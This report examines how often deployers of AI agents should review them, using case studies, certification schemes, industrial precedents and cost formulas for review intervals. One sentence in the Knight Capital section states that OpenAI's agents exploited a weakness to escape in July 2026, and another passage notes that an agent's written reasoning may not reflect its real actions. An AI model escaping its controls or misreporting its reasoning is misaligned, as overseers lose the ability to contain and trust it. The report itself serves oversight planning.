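Dayos, a company that automates business software, has the shortest review interval in IMDA's case studies. It uses an agent to handle its own staff's IT requests and sorts the requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fall into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them "biweekly", which probably means every two weeks rather than twice a week. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

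Dayos describes regular audits for the least dangerous actions because no engineer checks those in advance. The audits cover completed actions, and the case study doesn't describe a similar schedule for reviewing whether the tiers are still right, but Dayos plans to reconsider whether to give the agent some of the most dangerous tasks as safeguards improve.

The case study doesn't report the sample size or the number of errors found, so it can't show how well the audits work. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gets 1% of requests wrong and the reviewer reads 50 at random every two weeks. The chance that any one audit includes an error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. After six audits, the reviewer has read 300 requests and has about a 95% chance of having seen at least one error. Small audits can therefore find a persistent fault within about three months, as long as the reviewer recognises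 it and the agent stays the same.

It may be difficult to recognise. The Dayos reviewer reads a "reasoning chain", which records how the agent classified the request and how confident it was. IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The reviewer should therefore also check the system the agent changed, for instance to confirm the agent reset the right person's password.

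IMDA also recommends regular audits of the people who approve agents' actions. Besides override rates, it suggests looking at response times and at approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If one of the retailer's two approvers spends 20 seconds on claims that take the other four minutes, the managers should find out why.

### Quarterly tests and annual certificates

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents, and AIUC-1 is its private standard for them. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026, accredited outside auditors assess the controls, AIUC runs recurring technical tests, and AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate.

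AIUC doesn't specify what "recurring" means in that description, but other organisations give intervals. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists AIUC-1 certificates in its registry, describes quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. Fin, a company that sells a customer service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months.

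Descriptions of particular requirements agree with this. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces a mandatory control requiring outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives the same interval for outside tests of tool calls and harmful output. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* quotes AIUC as saying that it formally updates the standard each quarter. These are secondary sources, so a buyer should confirm the figures with AIUC. BSI performs the operational audits, but its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* doesn't give an interval.

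If the standard does change every quarter, a certificate could be several versions out of date before it expires. AIUC recommends that assurance records include the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, and any open findings. A deployer buying a certified agent should ask for all three, because the certificate shows only that the agent passed at some point in the past year.

AIUC's response gives an example close to the refund agent, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The controls are a list of permitted tools, limits on transactions, and a record of each tool call. An assessor then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

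The refund agent might well have passed such a test in October, because it never paid more than $200 without approval. Its excessive losses came from refunds it was allowed to make. AIUC says that the institution using the agent, not the assessor, decides whether the risk is acceptable. AIUC also discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, and warns that many organisations could share the same false confidence if they rely on the same few assurance providers or test methods.

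AIUC's list of changes that should prompt a reassessment is longer than IMDA's and covers scale, customers, geography, incidents and near misses. AIUC also proposes recording an "operating envelope", meaning the tasks, users, tools, counterparties and limits within which an organisation has approved the agent. If a change took the agent outside this envelope, the organisation would reconsider its decision to deploy the agent before expanding its use. If the retailer had recorded in January that claimants were people, the arrival of shopping agents would have taken its agent outside the envelope.

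### What the other published intervals cover

The developer of a model may review it on a different schedule from the deployer. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover the risks of its models and the safeguards against them. A deployer of one of those models can learn something about the model from the reports, but not whether its own refund limit is too high.

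The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to check that a company reviews its assurance policies at least annually or when something significant changes, and to look at whether reviews or outside assessments led to updates. The second check is useful because holding a review doesn't prove that anyone acted on its findings.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes quarterly or half-yearly reviews for public bodies, covering incidents, near misses, model updates, dependence on suppliers, and changes in how independently the system works. Between reviews, stricter controls would take effect automatically if conditions agreed in advance were met. Xavier acknowledges that the article doesn't test this proposal.

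The table also includes two intervals from earlier in this reference.

| Interval | Source | What people review |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Dayos | A sample of low-risk actions |
| Three months | AIUC-1 | Technical tests of the agent, and the standard itself |
| Three months, as an example | AWS | Whether the agent still fits business processes and rules |
| Three to six months | Anthropic | Risks from its models, and its safeguards |
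| Three or six months, proposed | Xavier | How a public body governs its AI |
| 12 months | AIUC-1 | The controls behind a certificate |
| 12 months | Australia's Digital Transformation Agency | Each high-risk use of AI by a government agency |
| No fixed interval | IMDA | Whatever a trigger affects |

Of these, the Australian requirement is the closest to a management review of one agent. The shorter intervals mostly apply to evidence that such a review would use, so a company that tests its agent every quarter could still go years without reviewing whether it should have the agent.

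### Intervals in trading, banking and chemical plants

Older fields also combine reviews held once a year or less often with separate checks on each change. In the EU, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to assess and validate their systems, algorithms, strategies and governance every year. The risk management function writes a report, internal auditors examine it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies found.

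The annual assessment includes a stress test, in which the firm tests its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume they handled in the previous six months. The retailer could easily do the same. If its busiest day in the past six months brought 300 claims, it could test the whole refund process, including the approvers, with 600. The same regulation also requires a designated person to review each material change before the firm makes it.

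In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance in 2011 on the models banks use for decisions such as lending. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted, to check that it was working as intended and that the existing validation was sufficient. A bank could conclude that its earlier tests were still good enough, so an annual review did not necessarily involve new testing. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate every model annually. Supervisors can change such guidance, so a bank should check the current text before setting a review interval based on the 2011 wording.

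US chemical plants have the longest review interval of the three. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard, companies that handle large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in each process. A team must update and revalidate that analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, and must include someone with experience of that process.

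Five years between reviews would be much too long without other safeguards. The same standard requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, equipment, technology and operating methods, except for replacing a part with an equivalent one. Companies must audit their compliance every three years. They must also begin investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one.

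The five-year review interval for chemical plants is tolerable because plants also have procedures for managing change, which a deployer of AI agents would have trouble copying. A plant's owner usually knows when someone replaces a reactor, but a model can change while keeping the same name, and new counterparties can appear without anyone's approval. The annual interval used in trading or banking may suit deployers better, though firms in both fields have more control over their own algorithms than the retailer has over its supplier's model.

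### Knight Capital's annual review

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its automated trading system ran out of control for about 45 minutes. A rule already required the firm to review its controls on such systems every year. In an October 2013 order against the firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong.

In the days before the accident, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started running.

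Power Peg no longer stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders into the market and traded more than 397 million shares. Employees trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

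Knight had some warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control used it to stop the orders.

The SEC concluded that Knight had not adequately reviewed its business to ensure that its controls were effective overall. The chief executive also had to certify every year that the controls complied with the rule. The SEC found the 2012 certification defective because it referred to processes for complying instead of certifying that the controls did comply.

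In October 2011, ten months before the accident, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added a check to a list, but according to the SEC, it didn't broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it fixed the weakness its agents had used but continued to assume that the agents could not escape.

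More frequent reviews wouldn't necessarily have caught the missed server, because Knight began installing the code only five days before the accident. A second technician checking the installation would have been a better safeguard, but Knight had no written procedure that required one. The unused function had been there for nine years, though, and a review should find a weakness like a limit that can't stop trading. Reviewers could have discovered the problem with the limit by asking to see what happens when the account reaches $2 million.

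Knight is an unusually well-documented failure, and regulators don't publish orders about annual reviews that prevented accidents, so we can't use the case to estimate how often reviews fail. But it shows that a legal duty to hold a review every year is not enough to prevent an accident.

### Do organisations with regular reviews do better?

When people examine an agent closely, they often find problems. In a Singapore government trial described by IMDA, testers gave an agent a citizen's details, some of them irrelevant, to use in an application for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included the irrelevant details. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it was given, so they could consider giving it more specific instructions.

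Finding a problem is useful only if somebody corrects it and that reduces harm. The best evidence on this comes from workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, used certification records and US injury data to compare workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 with similar uncertified ones. That standard required managers to review their safety system periodically, much as clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI.

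They found that workplaces with better safety records were more likely to become certified, and that certified workplaces went on to have fewer injuries and illnesses than the comparison group. Because certified workplaces tended to be safer already, a simple comparison of the two groups would exaggerate the benefit. Suppose certified workplaces go from 3 injuries per 100 workers to 2.7, while the others go from 5 to 4.5. The certified group now has 40% fewer injuries, but both groups improved by 10%, so certification may have added nothing.

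Comparing similar workplaces reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A factory might seek certification just after hiring a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries anyway. Certification also involves training, hazard assessments and outside audits as well as management reviews. The study therefore supports the whole package, and the review alone might not produce the same result.

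Random selection deals with the first difficulty. California's workplace safety regulator chose some businesses in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared these with eligible businesses that were not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

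This is good evidence that an inspection can prevent harm, but the inspectors came from outside and could fine the business. Managers reviewing a design they approved are less independent and have less reason to look for faults. Injuries are also easier to count than many of an agent's errors, such as refusing a valid refund claim. The result supports giving reviewers independence and the power to require corrections, but it is much weaker evidence about how often a deployer's managers should meet.

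### When a review becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave investigated why the safety case that the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had prepared between 2001 and 2005 did not prevent this. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

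Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was the best opportunity to prevent the accident but missed the most important dangers. The people preparing it generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so the work became largely paperwork. BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the analysis, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

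The project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off the work without properly checking it, and that its representatives hadn't read the relevant reports.

A review of an agent could fail in the same way. The refund agent's managers might note that it had run for nine months without a serious incident, copy last quarter's assumptions into this quarter's table, and sign it. Their record would have an owner, a date and a decision for every item, so an auditor who checked only for those entries would approve it.

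Holding reviews more often could make this worse. Suppose a company reviews 40 agents every quarter, and each review takes six people three hours. The reviews would take 2,880 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs, not counting time spent gathering evidence or making corrections. If reviewers aren't given time for this work, they will be tempted to copy the previous record.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but changing their contents. He wanted short, proportionate documents that the people operating the aircraft could understand and had largely written. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so the writers would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove the aircraft was safe. The retailer could make a similar change by asking "What would make us stop this agent?" before asking whether to continue.

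### Testing the reviewers

A deployer can also test whether its reviews work, for instance by making sure that reviewers seriously challenge the design. The 2011 US banking guidance called this "effective challenge" and defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get changes made. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. QinetiQ was organisationally separate from the Nimrod team, but this independence helped little because its staff hadn't read the reports.

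AIUC wants people who don't build or run the agent to question the test plan and pass marks as well as the results. At the retailer, an internal auditor could choose one important figure in the review papers and trace it to the original records. If the reported error rate is 1.8%, the auditor would read some of the 18 invalid claims and some of the 982 valid ones. The challenger should also write down any objections before the meeting, because they are harder to raise once senior managers have agreed.

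Another way is to plant faults and see whether the reviewers find them. The retailer already does this with its approvers by adding invented bad claims to their queue. The case for planting faults is strongest where real ones are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading a review paper is a different task, but managers who have seen ten clean reports in a row might pay less attention to the eleventh.

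Internal audit could test a management review by planting four faults in a practice version of the papers. It might list a tool the agent no longer needs, raise an alarm threshold, leave out a failed check and mark an unfinished action as complete. The managers would review the practice papers and learn which faults were planted before they saw the real papers, so that no planted fault could influence an actual decision. It would be useful to know if they missed two of the four, but four faults are far too few to give a reliable detection rate. Managers may also learn to spot the usual kinds of planted fault and still miss an unfamiliar problem.

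Two reviewers can estimate what they missed without planting anything. Suppose they examine the same design separately, and one finds 12 problems while the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer found half of all the problems, the total would be about 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 of an estimated 20 problems, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that every problem is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. In practice, both tend to notice the obvious problems, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the true total is probably higher than 20. Two people who trained together or use the same AI assistant may also miss many of the same problems.

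The deployer should also keep track of what its reviews change. A decision to let an agent continue may be right, but a long run of such decisions deserves attention. Suppose one agent in five has a serious problem and a review finds it half the time. Each review then has a 10% chance of finding a problem. Ten reviews of different agents would all find nothing about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), which is no reason for suspicion. Forty would all find nothing only about 1.5% of the time, which suggests that fewer agents have serious problems than the deployer assumed, or that its reviews miss more of them.

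Managers may make pointless changes if they know someone is counting them, so it is better to record what each decision should achieve and check later whether it did. In October the retailer's managers expected their changes to cut the quarterly loss on claims of up to $200 from $16,000 to about $9,300. After the first full quarter under the new limit, they can compare that figure with the actual loss. If the loss is still $16,000, they misjudged either the problem or the remedy, even if staff completed every action on time.

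## How should the review interval follow the pace of change?

The right review interval depends on how often changes make an agent's design inadequate, how much harm results, and how much a review costs. A quarterly review may therefore be too infrequent for one agent and a waste of money for another. Published measures of AI's pace of change help estimate only how often a design becomes inadequate, and only indirectly.

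### How fast is AI changing?

One measure of the pace of change is how often a new model takes the lead. Epoch AI scores language models on an index built from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, so some of these changes are within the margin of error. The count also leaves out strong models that never led, even though a company could switch its agents to one of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 161.00 in June against the leader's 161.29.

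METR measures pace by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. The estimate depends on the set of tasks as well as the starting year. With METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

Two outside analyses broadly support the recent rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but as its title suggests, the data fit several growth curves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The task lengths were less reliable, and one plausible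 kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3.

The effect of a doubling on a particular agent is harder to judge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, adds that the time horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone. An employee needs about five minutes for a refund claim, so a rise from five-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks is little evidence of how well an agent handles one.

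The pace can also change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and the estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check.

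Progress looks slower on work that is hard to check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks its models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. Reid and colleagues suggest that software engineering is an exception because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, which isn't the case when an agent refunds a customer who lied about a kettle.

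A supplier's retirement notice is a cruder measure of pace, but it applies to the deployer's own model. Anthropic's notices have ranged from 60 to 114 days. If managers meet every quarter and a 60-day notice arrives on a random date, the supplier will shut the model down before their next meeting about a third of the time. A model can also become unavailable sooner. On 16 June 2026, a week after Claude Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on its index but listed it as unavailable.

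### The rate that matters

None of these figures measures how often a change makes a particular design inadequate. A new leading model may not affect a shop whose supplier and customers keep using their old models. But a minor update to one popular shopping agent could double the shop's losses without appearing in any index.

The deployer therefore has to estimate the rate from its own records. Suppose a chain ten times the size of the retailer runs the same refund agent. Its inventory of other agents includes 12 that could do serious damage: the courier's agent and 11 popular shopping agents. Each changes noticeably three times a year, less than half as often as the lead changes on Epoch AI's index. The chain tests the refund agent after each of these 36 changes a year and finds that two push its losses over the stated limit. The rate of damaging changes, written λ, is therefore 2 a year.

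Two events in one year give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 7.2 events per year. The example also leaves out changes to the chain's own model, tools and legal duties, which a real estimate would have to include.

### A formula for the interval

The formula below is a highly simplified illustration. It assumes that damaging changes arrive randomly and independently, at an average rate of λ a year. The first change after a review causes harm costing *h* a year until the next review, and further changes before then add nothing. Each review costs *C*, always finds the problem, and immediately restores an adequate design.

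The probability that the design is still adequate *t* years after a review is e^(−λt). Averaged over an interval of *T* years, this gives the share of time for which the design is adequate, (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). The average yearly cost of reviews and harm together is therefore:

C/T + h[1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)]

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. If damaging changes are rare compared with reviews, each one goes unnoticed for about half an interval on average, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives for machines inspected at regular times. The harm then costs about λhT/2 a year, and the total is lowest when

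T ≈ √(2C/(λh))

The best interval is proportional to one over the square root of the pace of change, so quadrupling the pace halves the interval and doubling it shortens the interval by about 30%. If λT isn't small, the best interval T satisfies 1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT) = λC/h, which a spreadsheet can solve.

The chain needs to estimate *h*. The five changes that the retailer's managers found in October had raised its losses by about $46,000 a year. A similar failure at ten times the scale would cost roughly $460,000, or $480,000 with extra staff time. A review costs $20,000, mostly for investigating claims and running tests against shopping agents.

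With λ = 2, the approximation gives 75 days and the full formula about 87. With λ = 8, the approximation gives 37 days and the full formula about 54. The approximation gives too short an interval because it counts the harm from every damaging change, including those that arrive when the design is already inadequate.

| Time between reviews | Yearly cost if λ = 2 | Yearly cost if λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
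| One month | $278,000 | $370,000 |
| 54 days | $199,000 | $334,000 |
| 87 days | $182,000 | $350,000 |
| Six months | $217,000 | $402,000 |
| One year | $292,000 | $440,000 |
| No reviews | $480,000 | $480,000 |

At the lower rate, monthly reviews cost almost as much as annual ones, because monthly meetings and evidence cost the chain $240,000 a year. The cost hardly changes near the best interval, so a quarterly schedule costs less than $1,000 a year more than reviewing every 87 days. The managers don't need to know λ precisely to choose a reasonable date, because even if λ were at either end of its 95% interval, quarterly reviews would cost at most about $28,000 a year more than the best schedule.

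In the last column, though, reviewing more often recovers little of the cost of faster change. If the pace quadruples and the chain keeps its 87-day schedule, its yearly cost rises by about $168,000. Reviewing every 54 days instead recovers only $16,000 of that, or about a tenth.

The formula also shows why small deployers need cheap reviews. The original retailer would lose about $46,000 a year from the same kind of failure. If its review also cost $20,000, the best interval would be 21 months, and reviewing that often would save little more than $1,000 a year compared with never reviewing. With a narrower $2,000 review, the best interval would be back to about three months.

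### What inspection research adds

Engineers have studied versions of this problem since at least 1963, when Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out when to inspect a machine whose failure only an inspection can reveal. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) sets out the assumptions. Each inspection has a fixed cost, takes no time and always detects a failure, and an undetected failure costs a fixed amount per unit of time. The calculation ends at the first detected failure, whereas the chain repairs its agent and keeps using it. *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities* extends the analysis to repeated repairs and profit per unit of time, which is closer to the chain's position.

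Barlow and his colleagues allowed the risk of failure to change over time. In an example that Kaio and Osaki calculate, the risk rises as the machine ages, and the best plan is to inspect it after 123 units of time, then after another 77, then 70, then 67. The intervals shrink because the machine keeps aging even when it passes inspection.

An agent can age in a similar way. If the retailer's managers had reviewed the refund agent after the third of its five small changes, they could have found the design adequate and left all three in place. The next two changes would then have taken the agent over the limit. So when a review approves a design without undoing the changes made since the previous review, the next review should come sooner.

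Kaio and Osaki also compared the best schedule with three simpler methods. The worst of the three cost only about 0.5% more, which is another reason not to spend long on the exact date. For a deployer with no usable estimate of the failure rate, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst possible cost.

A company with several agents must also divide its reviews among them. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, show that reviewing an agent nine times as often because it changes nine times as often can be worse than reviewing every agent equally often. They studied how a search engine should refresh its stored copies of web pages, but their formula for the share of time a copy is up to date is the same as the one above for an adequate design. They also tested the assumption that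 changes are random by visiting about 720,000 pages daily for four months in 1999. The gaps between changes fit the assumption well, although daily visits couldn't reveal much about pages that changed several times a day.

Suppose one agent has nine damaging changes a year, another has one, and the company can afford ten reviews a year in total.

| Reviews of the fast-changing agent | Reviews of the slow-changing agent | Average share of time adequate |
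|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 5 | 69% |
| 7 | 3 | 71% |

Dividing the reviews in proportion to change is the worst of these plans, because the benefit of reviewing the fast-changing agent disappears quickly. Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that an equal division works better than a proportional one for any mix of different rates of change. Their best plan for five web pages that change between one and five times a day, with five visits a day to share among them, never visits the page that changes most often.

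If an agent changes too fast to be worth reviewing, the managers should narrow its permissions or suspend it. A search engine can stop refreshing its copy of a page that changes too fast and accept that the copy will be wrong, but a deployer can't let an agent pay out money without review.

The result also depends on treating all out-of-date time as equally bad. When Cho and Garcia-Molina instead minimised how long each copy had been out of date, the best plan was to visit faster-changing pages slightly more often, with 1.09 visits a day for the fastest and 0.84 for the slowest. That version suits cases where harm grows the longer a problem goes unnoticed, such as when a refund trick spreads among shopping agents. Agents may also differ in how much damage they can do. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* handles a similar difference by counting how often a user clicks on a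 wrong result, and a deployer could likewise weight each agent by its possible harm.

### When faster reviews no longer pay

A review keeps the design adequate only until the next damaging change, which arrives after 1/λ years on average, so it can prevent at most h/λ of harm. Once λC reaches *h*, a review costs at least as much as it can save, and no review schedule is worthwhile. For the chain, this happens at 24 damaging changes a year. Taken literally, the formula then implies that managers should never review the agent. In practice, they would have to change something else, because the design would be inadequate nearly all the time.

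Reviews run into practical limits well before that. If staff need three weeks to gather evidence, the chance that a damaging change makes the evidence out of date before the managers meet is 11% at λ = 2 and 37% at λ = 8.

The next table compares some other responses at λ = 8, using the full formula.

| Change | Best interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 days | $334,000 |
| A review costs $5,000 instead of $20,000 | 22 days | $182,000 |
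| Triggers catch three quarters of damaging changes at once | 87 days | $302,000, including six triggered reviews |
| Tighter limits halve the harm | 104 days | $216,000 |

Cheaper reviews help the most here. The chain could cut the cost by automating the collection of evidence, for example by rerunning a stored set of imitation claimants every week, so that managers receive the results instead of commissioning them. Saving money by not looking at the claims would not help, because the formula assumes that every review finds the problem.

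Tighter limits also work well, though the table leaves out the cost of delaying valid refunds.

If triggers, such as Singapore's four kinds, immediately catch six of the eight damaging changes each year, scheduled reviews have only two left to find, and the approximate interval between reviews doubles from 37 days to 75. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses a similar arrangement, in which a failure is discovered through its symptoms or an inspection, whichever comes first. Scheduled reviews matter most for problems whose symptoms appear late, such as the agent refusing valid claims.

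Triggers save little in the table because each triggered review costs $20,000, and two false alarms a year would cancel the saving. Even at the slower pace, a full review after each of the 36 changes would cost $720,000 a year. The chain therefore needs a cheap first test, perhaps 200 stored claims run against the changed counterparty, with a full review only if the agent fails. A retirement notice, however, should always trigger a review, because the supplier has announced that the approved design will stop working.

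The managers can also put an expiry date on a permission. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $100 without approval, but the limit drops to $25 if 120 days pass without a completed review. Missing the review deadline then reduces the agent's powers, whereas an ordinary permission would leave them unchanged. Expiry makes the most sense for powers that could do serious harm and that employees can take over at short notice.

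If a permission is about to expire on a Friday afternoon and refunds would pile up without it, managers will be tempted to renew it without checking anything. The rule should therefore require a new result before renewal, such as a recent sample of paid claims with losses below the limit. The chain also shouldn't let several agents' permissions expire in the same week, because it may not have enough employees to cover for them.

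Xavier recommends designing governance to work whether AI progress slows, holds steady or accelerates. The chain could keep a quarterly schedule and agree now on what would change it, so that nobody has to predict the pace of AI. For example, two damaging changes in one quarter might automatically lower the refund limit until the managers meet. A full year without a damaging change might allow them to review every six months instead.

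### Where the formula goes wrong

Damaging changes may not arrive independently. In Epoch AI's data, six companies released new models between 16 and 24 April 2026, and developers of shopping agents could easily upgrade in the same fortnight. If the chain's two damaging changes always arrived together, it would have one bad period a year instead of two, and the best interval would lengthen from 87 days to about 117. But if the pair did twice as much harm as a single change, the approximation would go back to 75 days. In either case, a review shortly after a burst of releases would probably be more useful than one on a fixed date. Li and Loguinov, in *Stochastic Models of Pull-Based Data Replication in P2P Systems*, work out how often a copy is current without assuming that changes arrive independently at a constant rate. Their approach would require dated records of counterparties' changes,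 which few deployers are likely to have.

The formula is least useful for rare disasters. Suppose there is a one-in-50 chance each year that the agent exposes every customer's address in a single night, at a cost of $5 million. This adds an average of $100,000 a year, and changing the review interval doesn't affect that figure unless a review happens to find the weakness first, because all the harm is done before the next meeting. The average is also misleading for a company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss. The managers should deal with this risk separately, as the retailer's managers did when they removed the agent's access to addresses.

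Real reviews also miss things. Kaio and Osaki allow for this with a probability *b* that an inspection misses an existing failure. In the present notation, their result for a constant failure rate becomes

T ≈ √(2C(1 − b)/((1 + b)λh))

If each review misses half of the damaging changes, the chain's approximate interval at λ = 2 falls from 75 days to 43. The calculation assumes every review has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. If the same managers read the same dashboard each time, they may miss the same fault each time, and meeting more often won't help. The money for extra reviews would be better spent on a different reviewer or a different kind of test.

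Kaio and Osaki found that when inspections are fallible and the failure rate is constant, the first interval should be longer than the later ones. A new machine is certainly working, but one that has passed an imperfect inspection may already have failed. In one of their examples, where inspections miss one failure in ten and never raise a false alarm, the first inspection comes after 15.1 units of time and the rest every 13.4. A newly approved agent may already be faulty, because its approval was also an imperfect inspection, so its managers have less reason to delay the first review.

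A review may be too unreliable to be worth holding. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* develops a rule for deciding this, based on the costs involved and the chance of detecting a failure. A deployer could estimate that chance at least roughly by planting faults, as described in the previous section. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for inspections that take time and can be wrong.

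The formula assumes the chain can always buy another review for $20,000. If the chain has 40 agents like this one, they need about 168 reviews a year at λ = 2 and about 269 at λ = 8. If it has only enough qualified people for 168, each extra review of one agent means one fewer for another, or less time for every review. The managers would do best to start with the agents that could cause the most harm, rather than allocate reviews in proportion to how fast each agent changes. They could also free reviewers by retiring the agents that save the least money.
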